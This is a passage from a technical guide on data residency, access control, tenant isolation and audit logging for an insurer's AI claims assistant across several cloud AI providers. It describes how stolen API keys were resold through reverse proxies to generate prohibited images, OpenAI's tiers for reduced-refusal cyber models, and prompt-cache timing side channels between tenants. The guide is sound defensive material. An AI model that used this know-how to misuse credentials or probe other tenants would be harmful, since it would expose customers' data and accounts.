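By contrast, a policy may fail to block global profiles. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* explains that Bedrock sets the requested region to "unspecified" when it checks permission for global routing. A policy that denies only named regions, such as Oregon, therefore doesn't block the request, but one that denies everything outside an approved list does, unless an administrator has added "unspecified" to the list so that another team can use global routing. AWS publishes a rule that explicitly blocks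 global profiles, and the insurer should apply it to every account that serves EU clients.

### Where the content stays afterwards

With some models, cross-region inference can now leave stored data behind, even though AWS's article on Zurich states that prompts and answers in the destination region "exist in memory only and are not stored or persisted".

An earlier version of AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* said that data "remains stored only in the source Region". AWS later revised it to say that data stays there "by default" and that any content stored for abuse detection stays in the destination region. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the models for which AWS stores such content. AWS keeps all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, it keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, for the same period.

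The article on Zurich covered older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AWS says its retention rules for Claude models released before Fable 5 haven't changed. A customer can therefore upgrade its model, keep the same regional settings and start leaving copies of its data in other countries. If a call to Fable 5 from Frankfurt runs in Stockholm, the call log stays in Frankfurt while the photograph and the letter may remain in Stockholm for 30 days. Storing them there is consistent with a promise to keep data in the EU, but not with one to keep it in Germany. With a global profile, the copy could be on another continent.

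AWS keeps nothing from calls to Claude Opus 4.8, which permits zero retention, but it retains all Fable 5 traffic. If Fable 5 declines to process a claim and the insurer's gateway retries it on Opus 4.8, AWS has presumably already kept a copy from the first attempt. An insurer that gives up Fable 5 and forbids retention has to forbid it in every region it calls from, because the AWS setting is regional.

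The location of the logs is more predictable. CloudTrail records a cross-region call only in the source region, and Bedrock's optional content log can deliver only to storage in the same account and region, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. But a customer can still accidentally send copies of CloudTrail records to another region. To keep the records for more than 90 days, a company can have AWS copy them from all regions into one storage bucket of its choice. If that bucket is in Virginia, user names and IP addresses from EU calls will be stored in the US even though every photograph stayed in Europe.

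### Anthropic's "inference_geo"

Customers who call the Claude API directly control where inference runs with the request field "inference_geo". According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, the field accepts only "us", which keeps inference in the US, and "global", the default, which allows any location Anthropic uses. The response includes a field of the same name under "usage" that shows where inference ran, so logging both values would reveal any mismatch. The setting works on Claude 4.6 and later models, and requests that include it for older models return an error.

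An administrator can also set limits for a workspace, a division of a customer's account with its own keys. "default_inference_geo" applies when a request omits the field, and "allowed_inference_geos" makes the API reject any value not on the list. Only the second restricts where requests run, because a programmer can override the default with one line of code.

None of this helps the car-hire firm, because there is no "eu" value, and a returned value of "global" wouldn't identify a country. Anthropic controls storage with a separate setting, the workspace geo, whose only available value is also "us". This setting also covers some processing, including image conversion, so a photograph from Munich may be prepared in the US before it reaches a model, wherever that model runs. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* directs customers who need European processing to AWS, Google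 Cloud and Microsoft.

Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* describes a separate US-only setting for the Claude apps, available to some Enterprise customers. The setting covers background work such as generating conversation titles, but not storage or connected services such as Slack.

### OpenAI's regional projects

An OpenAI customer chooses a region when it creates a project and then sends requests to a matching domain, such as eu.api.openai.com. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but inference in only three of them: the US, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. "Europe" here means the European Economic Area plus Switzerland, which is wider than the EU. If a customer selects the UK, OpenAI stores its data there but may process its prompts, and store them temporarily, somewhere else.

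A customer can also leave a project's region as global and choose a location for each request by changing the domain. This is convenient for an insurer with clients on two continents, but the same key and model name may then appear on both EU and US requests. The insurer won't be able to tell those requests apart later unless the gateway logs the full address it called.

OpenAI's regional commitment covers customer content but excludes what it calls system data, such as account details, usage statistics and billing information. System data also includes the schema for structured output, a template listing the fields the model should fill in. If an insurer named a template field after a client or policyholder, the commitment wouldn't cover that name. OpenAI arranges for requests to the EU and US domains to be decrypted inside the chosen region, so the text isn't readable at an entry point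 elsewhere.

A customer can use the European region only if OpenAI approves special retention controls, and images need a further approval. The claims assistant works from photographs, so the insurer should get the image approval before it promises anything to clients.

### Microsoft and Google

For the models it sells on Azure, Microsoft ties the processing location to the deployment, the named copy of a model that a customer sets up before calling it. A global deployment can process prompts in any Azure region, a data-zone deployment keeps processing within the US or the EU zone, and a regional deployment limits it to the smallest area. Microsoft says that stored data remains in the customer's chosen geography in all three cases, so knowing that data is stored in Germany is not enough to tell where the model runs.

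Microsoft's EU zone included Norway and Switzerland as of May 2026, and Microsoft may add regions from its wider EU Data Boundary without notice, so AWS's fixed profiles are easier to audit. Microsoft has apparently also changed what it means by "regional". It previously promised in its documentation to process requests in the deployment region, but the Japanese site Timewell quotes newer wording that lets requests move between regions in the same geography. A customer who relied on the earlier version should save a dated copy of the terms and ask Microsoft what applies now.

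Administrators can use Azure Policy, Microsoft's tool for company-wide rules, to forbid global deployments. But Microsoft's instant access feature, which is in preview, needs no deployment and can run in any region, so a rule about deployments presumably wouldn't apply to it. Microsoft's model router picks from a pool of models, and InfoQ (2026) points out that Microsoft's material doesn't explain what happens when one of them isn't available inside the data zone.

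Google Cloud's global endpoint provides the weakest record of where a request ran. Google tells customers with processing requirements not to use it because "you can't control or know which region" receives a request. AWS's global profiles may send data just as far, but AWS records the destination of each call.

Google's regional endpoints can also mislead customers about where processing happens. A Google Cloud article about Claude says they keep data and processing in a single location, but Google Cloud's *Where your data lives and is processed* promises only that processing stays within the wider country or multi-region area. For some models, that means within France or Germany, and for others it means anywhere in the EU. The insurer has to check the commitment for each model, because it may differ between models on the same endpoint.

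The options for a European customer compare as follows:

| Service | European option | What shows where the model ran |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | EU profile, or a single region for some models | "inferenceRegion" for each call that left the source region |
| Claude API (direct) | None | "inference_geo" in the response, "us" or "global" |
| OpenAI API | Europe, including Switzerland | The domain the customer called |
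| Microsoft Azure | EU data zone, or regional for some models | The deployment type |
| Google Cloud | EU multi-region, or in-country for some models | The endpoint, combined with the commitment for that model |

In the last three rows, the evidence is a setting the customer chose, which shows where the provider agreed to run the request. Bedrock's field instead records where, according to Bedrock, a particular request ran.

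### What restriction costs

Anthropic charges 1.1 times the standard rate for US-only inference on Claude 4.6 and later models, for every category of token. OpenAI adds 10% on its regional endpoints for eligible models released since 5 March 2026. AWS discounts global profiles by about 10% relative to geographic ones, so the EU profile costs about 11% more than the global one. Google Cloud says its global endpoints are the cheapest option for Claude.

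Most companies can afford to pay 10% more, and the insurer doesn't have to pay the extra on every request. If EU clients account for half of its spending, restricting only their requests adds about 5% to the bill. But the gateway must then identify each request's client before it selects an endpoint.

Reduced capacity could be the bigger drawback of keeping requests in one region. Nocaj and Rollwagen state that throughput with an inference profile can reach twice the default limit for a single region. Microsoft gives global deployments its highest default quotas and releases new models there first. OpenAI's Fast mode isn't available with EU residency for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6 Sol. If an insurer keeps requests in one region, its assistant may slow down or return errors after a hailstorm, when thousands of people report damage at once.

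Providers face the same pressure. Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, has a feature called flex routing that can move inference for European customers to the US, Canada or Australia at peak times. Microsoft turns it on by default for eligible customers who joined after 25 March 2026, though administrators can turn it off. Even if the insurer could fully restrict where its claims assistant runs, employees might still paste claims into Copilot, where different rules apply.

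### Testing "EU data stays in the EU"

Suppose the insurer sends the car-hire firm's requests to Bedrock's older endpoint in Frankfurt with an EU profile, and that its gateway falls back to Google Cloud's global endpoint when Bedrock returns errors. The gateway logged 225,000 attempts for the firm between 22 and 30 September. The insurer matches them with CloudTrail by request ID and gets this result:

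| Attempts | What the records contain | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | "awsRegion" is Frankfurt, no "inferenceRegion" | Frankfurt, according to AWS |
| 74,100 | "awsRegion" is Frankfurt, "inferenceRegion" is another EU region | The EU, according to AWS |
| 900 | Gateway entry for Google Cloud's global endpoint | Unknown |

The 900 fallbacks are only 0.4% of the total, but because of them the insurer can't support the claim. It can't show whether they stayed in the EU. If it had checked only CloudTrail, it would have found no problem, because AWS has no record of a request that went to Google. The search therefore has to start from the gateway's log. It also has to happen soon, because without longer-term storage, the CloudTrail records for 22 September disappear from the 90-day history around 21 December.

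For the other 224,100 attempts, the insurer can produce the profile ID, the two region fields and the policy that blocks global profiles. These records are good evidence for the claim about processing, but AWS wrote the region fields, and the insurer has no independent measurement of where the chips were. Its evidence about storage is weaker. If some of the requests went to Claude Fable 5, AWS's documentation implies that AWS kept copies in the EU regions listed in the log. By November the 30 days have passed, and the insurer has only AWS's statements as evidence of where the copies were and whether AWS deleted them.

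Part of the claim depends on the insurer's own practices, so it has to check where it keeps its gateway logs, backups and CloudTrail bucket, and whether any of the firm's clerks worked from outside the EU. OpenAI's commitment expressly excludes transfers caused by a user's location, and no provider could prevent a clerk on holiday in Florida from opening an insurance claim.

The insurer could truthfully tell the regulator that AWS's records show that 99.6% of the attempts ran in EU regions, that AWS says it stores any retained content in the region that processed it, and that it is unknown where the other 900 ran. It shouldn't say that the firm's data stayed in the EU. It should also remove the global endpoint from the fallback list for EU clients, even though some requests will then fail when Bedrock is overloaded.

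## Controlling who may call which model, and keeping tenants apart

One of the car-hire firm's draft letters contained a claim number belonging to another client. To explain how it got there, the insurer has to know which people and programs could reach both clients' data, which depends on permissions it set long before the complaint. The same permissions determine whether it can block one clerk, one firm or one stolen key without blocking everyone else.

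### Setting up access, step by step

The insurer should start with identities, because every later rule refers to them. Each clerk and each program needs one, including the claims assistant and any agent (a program in which a model chooses its own next steps). When an agent works for a clerk, the log should name both, and the agent should be able to read only what the clerk can. A common shortcut is to give the assistant a single identity that can read all 40 firms' files and rely on its code to pick the right ones. If that code has a bug, the database will return the wrong client's claim, because the assistant has permission to read it.

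The gateway also has to determine which firm a request belongs to. It should use the clerk's verified sign-in and ignore any firm name in the request itself, because a clerk or a faulty program could change that name.

The next step is to grant access to models by project, a division of a provider account with its own keys and settings. The insurer might have one project for the claims assistant, one for developers' tests and one for its security team. A developer trying out a new model then can't accidentally make it available to clients. Region rules also belong at the project level.

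OpenAI lets administrators set spending limits through its API, but a spending limit can be slow to act, as the two-hour delay on Claude Platform on AWS showed. A request limit in the insurer's own gateway takes effect immediately. A limit of 50,000 requests a day for each firm, twice the average, would leave room for a busy day and limit the damage from a stolen credential, but somebody must be able to raise it quickly after a hailstorm.

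Credentials should expire. An ordinary API key works until someone cancels it, and anyone who has a copy can use it. On Azure, the key is a random string of 52 characters, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over stolen keys. For production systems, Microsoft advises replacing keys with Entra ID, its sign-in service, which issues temporary tokens, or at least regenerating the keys regularly. If the insurer's gateway gives each clerk a token that lasts 15 minutes, a thief who copies one can use it for at most 15 minutes, unless the thief also controls the session that renews it.

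Old credentials have become more dangerous because AI agents can find and try them. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that models from four large developers got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, usually by simple methods such as trying exposed credentials.

Finally, someone has to review the list of identities and remove those that no longer need access. The insurer won't know that a clerk has left the car-hire firm unless the firm tells it, so it is safer for clerks to sign in through their employer's own account system. Even after access is revoked, a token keeps working until it expires unless the gateway checks a block list on every request.

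### Why one shared key fails

Theft of a provider key is easier to notice when the key serves only one firm. Putting one key into every program that needs it is simpler, but if somebody stole the insurer's shared key, the provider's call log would show the same key on the thief's requests and on everyone else's. If the thief sent 25,000 requests a day, the total would rise by 2.5%, which would look like ordinary variation. The same theft would double the traffic on a key that served only one average firm.

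Cancelling the shared key would cut off all 40 firms along with the thief. The insurer would then have to find every program that contained the key and replace the key in each one before the assistant could work again. A company in that position might well leave a suspect key active over a weekend.

A gateway can keep the provider key hidden from the firms and issue each one separate credentials, so the insurer can cut off one firm without affecting the others. But if the provider key leaks from the gateway, the thief can call the provider directly, and the gateway won't log those requests. The insurer should therefore have a separate provider key for each application on each cloud, and regularly compare its own request counts with the provider's.

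### OpenAI's approved access for cybersecurity

For some models, the provider also decides which customers may call them. In February 2026, OpenAI started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it described as "identity and trust-based". The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels. Daybreak Blue makes certain general-purpose models less likely to refuse defensive security work. Daybreak Red reduces refusals on more models and adds ones trained for cybersecurity, which can help with penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system).

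The specialist models answer far more of the requests that worry OpenAI. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports an internal OpenAI test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. The test measured how often the models responded, so it is weak evidence of their skill, but it shows that Daybreak Blue opens up very little of this work.

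Approval covers a particular person or service, organisation, project, model and product, and all of them have to match. Suppose OpenAI approves the insurer for Daybreak Red so that its security team can test the insurer's own website. According to OpenAI, several more things must happen before a request gets through:

1. An owner of the whole organisation switches on Daybreak Red for a named project. A project owner can't do this, and the default project isn't eligible.
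2. The team waits up to 15 minutes for the change to take effect.
3. Its program uses a key from that project and asks for an approved model, such as "gpt-5.6-cyber".
4. The request sets the field "access_programs.cyber" to "daybreak_red".

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI puts in its highest risk class for cybersecurity, needs a separate approval and accepts requests only from network addresses on the customer's list.

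The model name in a log therefore doesn't show what the caller could do with the model. GPT-5.6 Sol has standard safeguards in the claims assistant's project but may refuse less in the security team's. The insurer should log the project and the "access_programs.cyber" value with each call, and interpret a missing value according to the model. A request that omits the field gets standard safeguards on GPT-6.1 Terra, but the highest access level available to the project on earlier models.

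OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* lists "gpt-5.6-cyber" as the default snapshot behind "gpt-daybreak-red-latest", and OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* gives "gpt-5.6-sol" for the corresponding Blue alias. But the model an alias resolves to depends on the caller's approved access, so an organisation that also has approval for GPT-6 Cyber might get a different model from the Red alias. The documentation lists only the default, so the log should include the model reported in the response.

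Amazon Bedrock customers need the same enrolment, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*. The model names on Bedrock are more informative because they include the level of access. For example, the model ID for Daybreak Blue is "openai.gpt-daybreak-blue-5.6-sol".

OpenAI allows only internal use of Daybreak, so the insurer can't build it into the claims assistant, resell it or pass it on to client firms. Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red, and they need a physical security key, not just a passkey stored on a phone. Users can also lose approval for reasons they didn't cause. After finding a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

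### Suspending one user instead of all of them

Providers can also withdraw access after misuse. With OpenAI, how many people lose access depends on whether the customer sends a "safety_identifier" for each end user. OpenAI recommends this field but does not require it, and its *How to incorporate a safety identifier* says it replaces an older field called "user".

OpenAI uses automated systems to look for suspicious activity on API models it classes as High or Critical for cybersecurity. If the activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to those models. If each user has a separate identifier, it can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings; otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation. If the claims assistant used one of these models without separate identifiers, one clerk's activity could make all 40 firms lose access. The suspension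 lasts seven days unless the customer successfully appeals.

OpenAI also checks individual requests from customers with zero data retention. It may block a suspicious request with the error "cyber_policy", even partway through a streamed answer. One such error doesn't mean that OpenAI has suspended the user.

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which covers GPT-5, describes a harsher block. A clear policy violation leads to a complete block on the identifier, which OpenAI can't currently undo. The whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations, so sending identifiers doesn't fully protect the other users. OpenAI also expects the customer to stop a blocked person from opening a new account.

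The identifier has to be stable and belong to one person. If the insurer sent the car-hire firm's name for all its clerks, one clerk's behaviour could get the whole firm blocked. If it generated a new value for each session, OpenAI couldn't link repeated misuse to the same person or keep a suspended user out. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing a username or email address, turning it into a fixed string that doesn't show the original. A plain hash protects a clerk's identity only weakly, though, because anyone with a staff list can hash every address and look for a match. A random ID is better if the insurer keeps the table that links IDs to clerks.

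The identifier also has to pass through the gateway intact. Vercel's *Safety identifiers*, documentation for one commercial gateway, sets a limit of 64 characters. A SHA-256 hash written in hexadecimal is exactly that long, so adding a prefix for the client firm would exceed the limit. The gateway should create or check the identifier itself, because otherwise a suspended clerk could edit the request to use someone else's identifier.

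### Stolen and resold access

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images. Its amended complaint, filed in February 2025, alleges that a group stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and built a service around them. Users typed their requests into a simple program called de3u. A reverse proxy, a server that relays traffic between users and the destination, sent the requests to Azure with the stolen keys. Users didn't have to find a key or write any code. Microsoft says the defendants produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

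Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group it calls Storm-2139 into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users. An anonymous tip to Microsoft's lawyers mentioned a proxy with more than 3,500 users, though the sender may have been trying to blame a rival. Microsoft obtained a court order and seized a website that the group relied on.

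Microsoft's two accounts differ slightly on how the members obtained the keys. The article says that they collected exposed credentials from public sources. The complaint says that the precise method for all the keys is unknown. It mentions programs that search published code for keys, as well as break-ins to the places where companies store them. A company can prevent some leaks by scanning its code for keys before publishing it, but it should still assume that a key may leak in a way it never discovers.

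Resold access has since turned up in attacks on companies. In November 2026, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agent software paired with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers". Johnson (2026) reported the warning for the news site CyberScoop in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The officials said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that they also said the tools gave attackers no capability beyond what a typical attacker could already get.

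An illegal reseller might use stolen keys or accounts opened under false names. If it used the insurer's key, the insurer would pay for an attack on someone else, and the provider would record the insurer as the caller. The attacker might not get the model they paid for, since some relays substitute cheaper ones.

Call logs can reveal this kind of theft without any prompts or answers. The most useful signs come from comparing the provider's records with the gateway's:

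| Sign in the call log | Why theft could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The provider counts more requests than the gateway | The thief calls the provider directly | A developer has a key outside the gateway, or the gateway lost log entries |
| A key works from a new network address | The requests come from a reseller's proxy | The insurer has moved a server |
| A text-only application starts generating images | Buyers want a different service | A team is testing a new feature |
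| Refusals or content-filter errors rise sharply | Buyers want prohibited content | The provider has changed its classifiers |
| One key tries many models in a few minutes, mostly with errors | Someone is checking what a stolen key can do | A deployment script is running its tests |
| A key stays busy through the night | Buyers are in other time zones | An overnight batch job is running |

None of these signs proves theft, and a patient thief could avoid most of them. They are much easier to spot on a key with a narrow purpose. An image request on the claims assistant's key is suspicious, but on a key shared by the whole company it could come from the marketing department. Misuse spread over many accounts is even harder to detect, because each account may look normal by itself.

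### Keeping tenants apart on shared hardware

The insurer also has to separate the tenants' data wherever it keeps it, starting with its own storage, because permissions on models don't do this. It can give each firm its own database, or keep all the claims in one database that automatically filters every query by firm. Separate databases are harder to misuse, but the insurer has to maintain 40 of them. Either option is safer than relying on each programmer to remember to add the filter.

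Encrypting each firm's files with a different key limits the damage if someone steals a backup. But if the assistant's identity is allowed to use all 40 keys, the encryption won't stop a bug in the assistant from opening the wrong firm's file. Permission to use each key has to depend on the firm named in the clerk's token.

Caches need the same treatment, and there are two kinds. An answer cache, which some gateways offer, stores complete answers and returns one when a similar request arrives. If it ignores the tenant, one firm can receive an answer written for another. A prompt cache, or key-value cache, stores intermediate results from recent prompts so that servers don't have to process the same opening text again.

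If several customers share a prompt cache, one of them could learn something about another's prompts from response times. An unusually fast response can show that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The cache doesn't insert text into anyone's answer.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether 17 providers had this problem in September and October 2024. They used their own accounts in the roles of victim and attacker, and prompts made of random letters, so the audit exposed no real customer's text. For each service they collected 250 response times for prompts that the server might have cached and 250 for new ones. If the service doesn't cache at the level under test, both sets of times come from the same distribution, so the null hypothesis was

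D_hit = D_miss.

They compared the two sets with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic is

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)],

where F(t) is the share of responses that arrived within time t. They reported caching only if the p-value was below 10⁻⁸, so a false alarm was extremely unlikely. With 250 samples on each side, the usual large-sample formula puts the threshold for D at about 0.27. At some response time, in other words, the share of possibly cached prompts already answered had to be about 27 percentage points higher than the share of new ones.

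The researchers started with two requests from the same user and then tried different users in the same organisation and users in different organisations, moving to a wider level only if they had found caching at the previous one. They found caching at eight of the 17 providers, and seven of those shared a cache among all customers on at least one model:

| Widest sharing detected | Services |
|---|---|
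| All customers | Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity, Replicate, and one embedding model at both Azure and OpenAI |
| One organisation | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
| No caching detected | Amazon Bedrock, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together AI, and GPT-4o mini on Azure |

OpenAI appears in two rows because it kept organisations' caches separate on its chat model but not on its embedding model, which converts text into numbers for searching. An insurer that had checked only the chat model could have missed the shared cache used in searching its old claims.

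A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, and doesn't establish that a provider kept its customers apart. The audit did not detect prompt caching at DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek had publicly announced it. The speedup from caching may have been too small or too variable for the test to detect.

The researchers told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. The results describe particular models in 2024 and aren't a sound basis for judging those companies now.

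Companies that run open models for several tenants have to deal with this risk themselves. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the security conference NDSS, examines how users' prompts can leak through shared key-value caches in software that serves many tenants. It concerns attackers learning prompts they don't already have, whereas the audit by Gu and colleagues tested for the presence of a known prompt. A company can prevent reuse between tenants by giving each one a separate cache, but shared opening text, such as a standard system prompt, must then be processed once per tenant.

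A relay or gateway can undo the provider's separation of customers. As *KeyPooling* (2026) describes, if a relay sends all its customers' requests through one account, the provider's cache can't distinguish between those customers, so they may share cached results. Promptfoo's *Side channel* summarises the experiments, in which customers' requests reused each other's cached results in five gateway configurations that the researchers had deliberately set up this way. *KeyPooling* concludes that isolation depends on the exact path a request takes, so a company can't infer it from the model's name or from its account with the relay.

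The insurer's gateway has the same weakness if it puts all 40 firms behind one provider account. Creating a separate project for each firm may not help if the provider shares its cache across the organisation, so the insurer has to ask at what level the provider separates caches. The risk is probably small, because clerks use the assistant through its screen and can't send arbitrary prompts or measure response times precisely. But two of the client firms may be competitors, and a firm that calls the gateway with its own software would have more opportunity to do both.

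OpenAI now says its prompt caches may hold encrypted key-value data on local GPU machines for up to 24 hours. Encryption protects the data if someone copies it from the machine, but doesn't determine which customers' requests can reuse it.

None of this explains the stray claim number. As Gu and colleagues note, reusing a prompt's cached results leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so a working prompt cache can't put another client's number into a letter. The insurer should look for the number in the prompt that produced the letter. If it is there, either the clerk uploaded the wrong document or the insurer's software retrieved the wrong claim. If it isn't, the likely causes are an answer cache that didn't keep tenants' answers separate, a mix-up between two responses, or a number the model invented that happened to be real.

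### Access by the provider's own staff

A provider's employees may also be able to read what customers send. The main controls are requiring approval before access, recording each access, and, least commonly, letting the customer see a version of that record.

Microsoft's complaint describes how Azure OpenAI stored and reviewed customer data as of February 2025. Microsoft logically separated stored prompts and answers by customer resource, and reviewers could open them only if the abuse-monitoring system had flagged them. A reviewer looked up each item by request ID, from a secured workstation, after a team manager had approved temporary access. Reviewers for services deployed in the European Economic Area were also located there. These rules are sensible, but a customer can't tell from them whether anyone read a particular prompt or answer.

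Anthropic goes further for some customers. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to Claude Fable 5 and its successors, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags the content, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Eligible organisations can add audit logs that show them this access, and can manage the encryption keys for their own data. Anthropic writes the audit log, so it shows only the accesses that Anthropic recorded. The insurer should still ask for it, because without it the insurer can show the car-hire firm only a general promise.

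OpenAI's rules on human review depend on the data retention arrangement. Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, it keeps encrypted content but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, which it can impose for some models when it is investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may review content that its classifiers flag. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review even under zero data retention. An insurer that handles photographs of injured children should tell its clients that a reviewer could see one if a classifier flags it by mistake.

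The same controls need to cover the insurer's own employees, since its content log may hold letters and photographs from all 40 firms. A support engineer investigating one firm's complaint should get access to that firm's records for a limited time, with a colleague's approval. The firm should be able to ask for a record of that access afterwards.

### The insurer's permissions and how to test them

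The insurer can test most of these rules without real claims by inventing two client firms, each with a clerk and a few distinctively numbered claims.

| Identity | May do | May not do | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Use the assistant on the clerk's own firm's claims | See another firm's claims | Ask for a claim from the other invented firm. Its number should appear in neither the answer nor the prompt sent to the model |
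| Claims assistant | Call its two approved models for the firm in the clerk's token | Call other models or choose the firm itself | Request a third model, then put the other firm's name in the request. The gateway should reject the first request and ignore or reject the name in the second |
| Letter-drafting agent | Read what its clerk can read | Continue after the clerk loses access | Suspend the clerk halfway through a task. The agent's next call should fail |
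| Developer | Use the test project with invented claims | Read production keys | Try to open a production key from a developer's account |
| Security team | Use Daybreak Red on the insurer's own systems | Use it for client work | Request "gpt-5.6-cyber" directly from both projects. It should work only in the security team's |
| Gateway | Use the provider keys and create safety identifiers | Accept an identifier supplied by a clerk | Send a false identifier. The outgoing request should contain the correct one |
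| Support engineer | Read one firm's content log for an hour after approval | Read other firms' logs or keep access | Try the other firm's log at once and the approved one after an hour. Both attempts should fail and appear in the access record |
| Duty administrator | Suspend one clerk, firm or key | Read claims | Suspend one invented firm while both are sending requests. Record the time of its last successful request and check that the other firm still gets answers |

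The last test measures how long it takes to switch off the assistant for one firm, which the investigator asked about. If tokens last 15 minutes and the gateway doesn't check a block list, this could take up to 15 minutes, during which an average firm would send about 260 more requests.

For the Daybreak test, the insurer should send real requests rather than rely on OpenAI's list of available models, which may omit some that a project can use. It should also check why each forbidden request failed, because a misspelt model name or an expired key also produces an error, and the test would then appear to pass even if access were unrestricted. The insurer should therefore pair each forbidden request with a permitted one that differs in only one respect, such as the project or the firm, and confirm that the permitted one succeeds.

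## Building a log that can be searched and trusted

The insurer's permissions narrow down who could have put another client's claim number into the car-hire firm's letter. To find out what happened, the investigator needs records of that request and reason to believe nobody has changed or removed them.

### Three records of one letter

The insurer should keep a call log, a content log and traces, because each leaves out something the others contain.

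The call log holds the least sensitive data and is the easiest to search. If a clerk asks a model for help with a letter, the log can show that the request went to Claude Fable 5 at 10:14 and produced 340 tokens, but it doesn't contain the letter.

The content log contains both the letter and the prompt, so the investigator can check whether the stray number was already in the prompt. But according to AWS's documentation, Amazon Bedrock's version identifies the caller by AWS identity, which may be the same for all 40 firms when requests come from the gateway. The region field gives the region where the insurer made the call, which may not be where the model ran, and the model field may contain only an inference profile.

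A trace could show that the assistant's database search returned the wrong firm's claim before the application built the prompt. But the application writes the trace, so the trace usually omits anything the gateway or provider changed afterwards. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces, which is enough to find slow steps. If the insurer kept one in ten, most of the disputed letters would have no trace, so it should keep every trace that involves a claim.

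The investigator can combine the three records only if they share an ID, and the providers don't supply one that works across clouds. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents* explains that the service receiving a call generates the request ID. If Bedrock fails and the gateway retries the letter on Google Cloud, Google's ID will be unrelated to AWS's. The gateway therefore has to create its own ID when the clerk's request arrives, write it to all three records and store each provider's ID beside it. The investigator can then start from either provider's records and find the other attempt.

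If the connection drops before Bedrock replies, the gateway never receives AWS's ID. The insurer can prepare for this by sending its own ID with each request. On Bedrock's older endpoint, bedrock-runtime, the content log includes any tags the caller supplies as "requestMetadata". On the newer one, bedrock-mantle, CloudTrail can copy the "metadata" field of requests in OpenAI's formats, but AWS lists no such field for requests in Anthropic's format. The insurer's ID should be random, since CloudTrail stores it exactly as sent.

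When a streamed answer ends, CloudTrail writes an extra event that holds the token counts. This event has its own request ID and records the original call's ID in a field named "parentRequestId". A search for the original ID has to check that field as well as the usual one, or it will miss the extra event.

Traces matter most for agents, which may act before anyone reads their output. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an action may already be complete by the time OpenAI's checks stop an agent. It tells customers to keep the request and response IDs, the tool calls and the application's own records. If the letter-drafting agent had already emailed a letter, the insurer would have to check the trace or the email system to find out.

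### What to record for each attempt

The gateway should write a call-log entry for every attempt. The table lists the fields and their nearest equivalents in *Gen AI*, a list of field names from OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports its activity.

| Field | What the gateway stores | Nearest OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| Request ID | A random ID, the same for every attempt | The trace's ID, which may cover several requests |
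| Attempt | Its number and the reason for it | None |
| Provider's IDs | Every identifier in the response | "gen_ai.response.id" |
| Tenant | The client firm, from the clerk's verified sign-in | None |
| Caller | The clerk, the program and any agent working for the clerk | "gen_ai.agent.id", for the agent only |
| Credential | The project and the ID of the key, never the key itself | None |
| Requested model | The exact name sent | "gen_ai.request.model" |
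| Serving model | The name reported and the response field it came from | "gen_ai.response.model", without the source |
| Destination | The provider and the full endpoint address | "gen_ai.provider.name" and "server.address" |
| Region | Where the call arrived and, if reported, where the model ran | None |
| Configuration version | An ID for the exact system prompt, settings, gateway rules and application code | Separate fields for some settings, such as "gen_ai.request.temperature" |
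| Safety decision | Which filter acted, why, and what it did | None, though "gen_ai.response.finish_reasons" may reveal a refusal |
| Tokens | Input, output, cached and reasoning tokens | "gen_ai.usage.input_tokens" and related fields |
| Time | When the attempt started and ended, in UTC | The start and end of the recorded step |
| Content | The location and hash of the prompt, images and answer | "gen_ai.input.messages" and "gen_ai.output.messages", which hold the text itself |
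| Position | The entry's number in the whole log and among the tenant's entries, and the previous entry's hash | None |

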